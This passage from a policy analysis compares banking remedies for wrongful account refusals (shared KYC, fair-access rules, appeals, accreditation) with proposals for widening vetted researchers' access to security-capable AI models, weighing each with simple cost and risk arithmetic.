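A shared KYC utility collects a customer's documents once and lets many banks use them, which reduces *c*. Singapore's banks and regulator planned one for business customers but dropped it in 2018 because it would have cost too much. SWIFT has run a registry for correspondent banks since December 2014, which may have slowed the retreat of correspondent banks but did not stop it. A bank that uses a shared file doesn't have to collect the documents itself, but it still has to judge the risk and answer for its mistakes.

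Treasury has considered spreading the cost differently, through a publicly chartered company that would combine payments from several small countries' banks into one account large enough to interest an American bank. This would raise *m* but would not make the payments less risky, as Just Security acknowledges.

Freelance researchers could pool their accounts in a similar way. Suppose each of 20 researchers brings in $300 a year, costs $150 to check and carries an expected loss of $200. The provider would lose $50 on each, so it refuses them all. If they formed a cooperative that the provider could review for $1,000, the check would cost $50 per member and the provider would accept them. Pooling would not help researchers whose expected loss was $500, unless the cooperative also supervised its members well enough to reduce *p*.

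A shared register of verified defenders would save applicants from repeating checks at each AI company, but it could also spread one company's mistake to all of them. The World-Check entry on Finsbury Park Mosque threatened to spread a mistake among banks in the same way. Recording only the people who passed would reduce this danger, though companies might start to distrust anyone missing from the register.

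### Fair-access rules

The Trump administration's 2025 executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* requires banking decisions to rest on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It targets "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning restrictions based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on a lawful business that the bank disfavours for political reasons. The order therefore does little about de-risking caused by cost, such as when a bank drops a money transmitter because the account loses money.

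The order gave regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their guidance and examination manuals. It also directed them to look for offending banks and to fine or otherwise penalise those that had broken the law. Lenders in the Small Business Administration's loan programmes had to look for customers and applicants they had wrongly refused and offer them service. The order gave customers no right to sue under it.

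The OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) announced that the OCC and the FDIC may no longer criticise or penalise a bank over reputation risk, or encourage it to close accounts on that basis. This removes one source of pressure on banks, but customers and newspapers can still punish a bank over the clients it serves.

In October 2026, the OCC published its full findings on the nine largest national banks, based on about 420,000 pages of bank documents. Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) reports that all nine had policies that may have restricted customers over their beliefs or lawful business. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said the banks had made some efforts to change but doubted they would be enough. The announcement did not include the number of customers who had regained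 service. Critics disputed the findings, and Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reports that experts saw political motives in them.

Gould also complained that some banks had "created procedural frictions that achieved the same result" as cutting customers off. AI companies could do this too, for instance by letting freelancers apply but requiring security equipment that few of them own. A rule that banned only outright refusals would not prevent this.

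The main objection to fair-access rules is that they force companies to take risks they would rather avoid. Gould denies that the OCC is making banks serve everyone. In January 2021, the OCC finalised a stricter rule that would have required large banks to justify refusals with quantified, impartial standards, but it never took effect. Florida and Tennessee have passed their own laws barring banks from refusing customers over their political opinions or religious beliefs, among other grounds. In July 2024, the US Treasury warned Congress that laws like Florida's could interfere with banks' efforts to stop money laundering and terrorist financing.

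An AI rule could require individual assessment, which would end Google's exclusion of individuals without obliging it to accept any particular person. If 10,000 individuals applied and each review cost $150, the reviews would cost $1.5 million. Google could afford that, but the expense would give reviewers an incentive to refuse everyone quickly, so the rule would work only if an outsider could inspect a sample of the decisions.

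### Accreditation and vouching

Several proposals would give AI companies better evidence about applicants. An independent body could examine a security tester once and issue a credential that every AI company accepted. This would lower *c*, and also *p* if accredited testers misused models less often.

A money transmitter's licence is a kind of accreditation, but many banks in the World Bank's survey did not trust official supervision of such firms. Accreditation would likewise save an AI company work only if the company trusted the accreditor or the law protected it for relying on the accreditation. The accreditor would also become a new gatekeeper, whose fees could exclude freelancers who are already excluded. Researchers in countries without an accreditor could be worse off.

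Bug bounty platforms already know many independent researchers, so they could vouch for them with little extra work. A platform could confirm that a researcher had reported real flaws and been paid for them, without revealing confidential details. This would help Ines, the freelancer in the earlier example, who has a record of reporting flaws but no company.

Checking payout history would help the company identify safer applicants, but it would make beginners look riskier. Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and 60% of honest applicants but only 5% of malicious ones have a payout history. About 1 in 12,000 applicants with a history would be malicious, compared with about 1 in 420 without one, so beginners would look more than twice as risky as they did before.

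Attackers would also adapt by buying established accounts or reporting a few minor flaws. If 30% of attackers acquired a payout history, about 1 in 2,000 applicants with such a history would be malicious. Even a genuine professional record doesn't prove good faith. In 2025, American prosecutors charged a ransomware negotiator and an incident-response manager with carrying out ransomware attacks. Payout history should therefore count in an applicant's favour without replacing monitoring, and companies should offer beginners another way to qualify.

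### More ways to prove identity, and a human appeal

An applicant whose residence card won't scan could instead use a passport chip, visit an office in person (as Login.gov users can), or have an employer confirm their identity. A 2025 order gave American banks some of the same flexibility by letting them collect a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer.

Each additional verification route gives attackers another option, and they will choose the weakest. If three routes each let through 5% of impostors, and impostors can try all three, about 14% will get in. Companies can limit this risk by allowing an alternative only after specific failures, such as an unreadable document, and by making it at least as strict as the original check.

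A human appeal would catch mistakes that no automatic route can fix. It adds to *c* only for applicants who fail, so the cost per applicant is small. However, a persuasive impostor may find a tired reviewer easier to fool than software. Reviewers therefore need new evidence to examine, and a second person should approve access to the most dangerous abilities.

British bank customers can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. People refused access to an AI model can appeal only to the company that refused them, if at all. An outside reviewer would be more credible, but would need access to sensitive security evidence and the authority to overrule the company. Overruling the company would raise the fair-access problem again, because the company would be liable for a user it had tried to refuse.

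A company could test human appeals by extending the random review of refused applicants described earlier. It would offer a review to a random half of those who failed its checks and compare how many in each group eventually gained access. The experiment would probably be too small to show whether appeals increase misuse, because serious misuse is rare.

### Publishing refusal and error rates

Publishing figures on rejections would make false rejections embarrassing, as false acceptances already are, though it would not directly change any term in the calculation. The British Parliament's inquiry into account closures and the OCC's review suggest that companies can produce such figures when someone with authority asks.

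A single refusal rate would be easy to manipulate. Google's refusal rate for individuals is zero because individuals can't apply. A company could also discourage weak applicants with a long form, or record refusals as incomplete applications. To prevent this, an auditor would have to set common definitions and check a sample of cases. Published rates could also help attackers find the most lenient company, although they could learn much of that from forums.

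### Free credits and limited outputs

Free credits help people who qualify for access but can't afford to use it. Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, following $4 million in direct donations through Project Glasswing. Grants can pay for fixing flaws in widely used projects, automating that work or trying new ways to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund began with a small number of larger pilot grants.

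Lack of money is an obstacle for volunteer maintainers, but it isn't usually why an AI company refuses a security researcher. A credit costs the company money without reducing *c*, *p* or *L*, and the company still decides whose projects deserve help.

Giving customers a model's results without direct access, as Anthropic does with its code scans, may widen access more because it reduces *p* for each customer. Anthropic is also building Mythos 5 into partners' security products on the same principle. But a list of patches reveals where the flaws are, and testers who need a working exploit still have to apply for direct access. Customers also depend on which partners Anthropic chooses, which makes those partners gatekeepers.

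### Vetting people by the access they need

The June shutdown prompted another proposal, this one about AI companies' employees rather than their customers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that laboratories should be able to employ foreign researchers without treating nationality as proof of danger. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, so a blanket ban would exclude many of them.

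This proposal is based on the technology control plan, which defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to controlled information. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and a search of official lists. People who use unreleased models or test for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, business and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would undergo the most rigorous investigation.

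Under a similar system for customers, foreign researchers would be assessed on their conduct and connections instead of being rejected for their nationality. The deeper checks are slow and intrusive, so they would be easier to justify for 25 users testing a power grid than for millions of ordinary subscribers. Access tiers already match scrutiny to danger to some extent, so the system would add a way to assess foreigners individually after an export order.

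The legal difficulties are considerable. California requires employers who commission certain background reports to let the candidate request a copy, which is awkward if the report contains counterintelligence information. The article suggests that the government could keep such information and give the company only a recommendation. A refused customer would then face a decision based on secret evidence, with little chance of correcting an error. Some exclusions would also remain, because existing exceptions to export licensing do not cover Chinese nationals, and each licence application covers one person.

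### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies that banks have lived with by how well the evidence supports them as a way to keep lawful customers.

| Remedy tried in banking | Main effect on the calculation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Right to a basic account | Overrides a low *m* | An established right for consumers; refusals continue for people with unusual papers |
| Shared KYC | Lowers *c* | In use among correspondent banks, but withdrawals continued; one major project abandoned over cost |
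| Humanitarian exemptions | Lower *L* for some payments | Legal risk reduced; effect on accounts not established |
| Fair-access rules | Remove regulators' reputation concerns from *L* | Official rules changed; little evidence about customers who regained service |
| Official guidance | Meant to lower *p* | Withdrawals continued for years after it |

Britain's notice rule is too new to rank against other remedies, and FinCEN has not finished its programme rule. The FATF changed its standards in 2025, but customers will notice a difference only when countries and banks act on the changes.

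Every AI proposal is untested as a remedy for wrongful refusals. They differ in how close the available evidence comes.

| AI proposal | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several ways to prove identity | Login.gov offers an in-person route | Attackers choose the weakest route |
| Human appeal | Independent complaints body for British bank customers | Persuasive impostors |
| Outputs without direct access | Anthropic has offered it since August | No help to people who need exploits |
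| Accreditation | Banks often distrusted transmitters' licences | A new gatekeeper |
| Vetting by sensitivity of access | Long use for employees, not customers | Secret evidence and slow checks |
| Published refusal and error rates | Official inquiries obtained similar bank data | Companies can manipulate the categories |
| Payout history | None | Penalises beginners; attackers can buy accounts |
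| Free credits | Grants under way, with no results yet | Does not address refusals |

Giving users several ways to prove their identity and an appeal to a human comes first, because these remedies correct a known kind of error and a provider can introduce them without new legislation. Neither would help a researcher whom the provider identified correctly but expects to lose money on. Helping that researcher would require lowering the provider's expected loss, through better evidence of good faith, tighter limits on what the model will do, or an arrangement in which someone else bears part of *L*.
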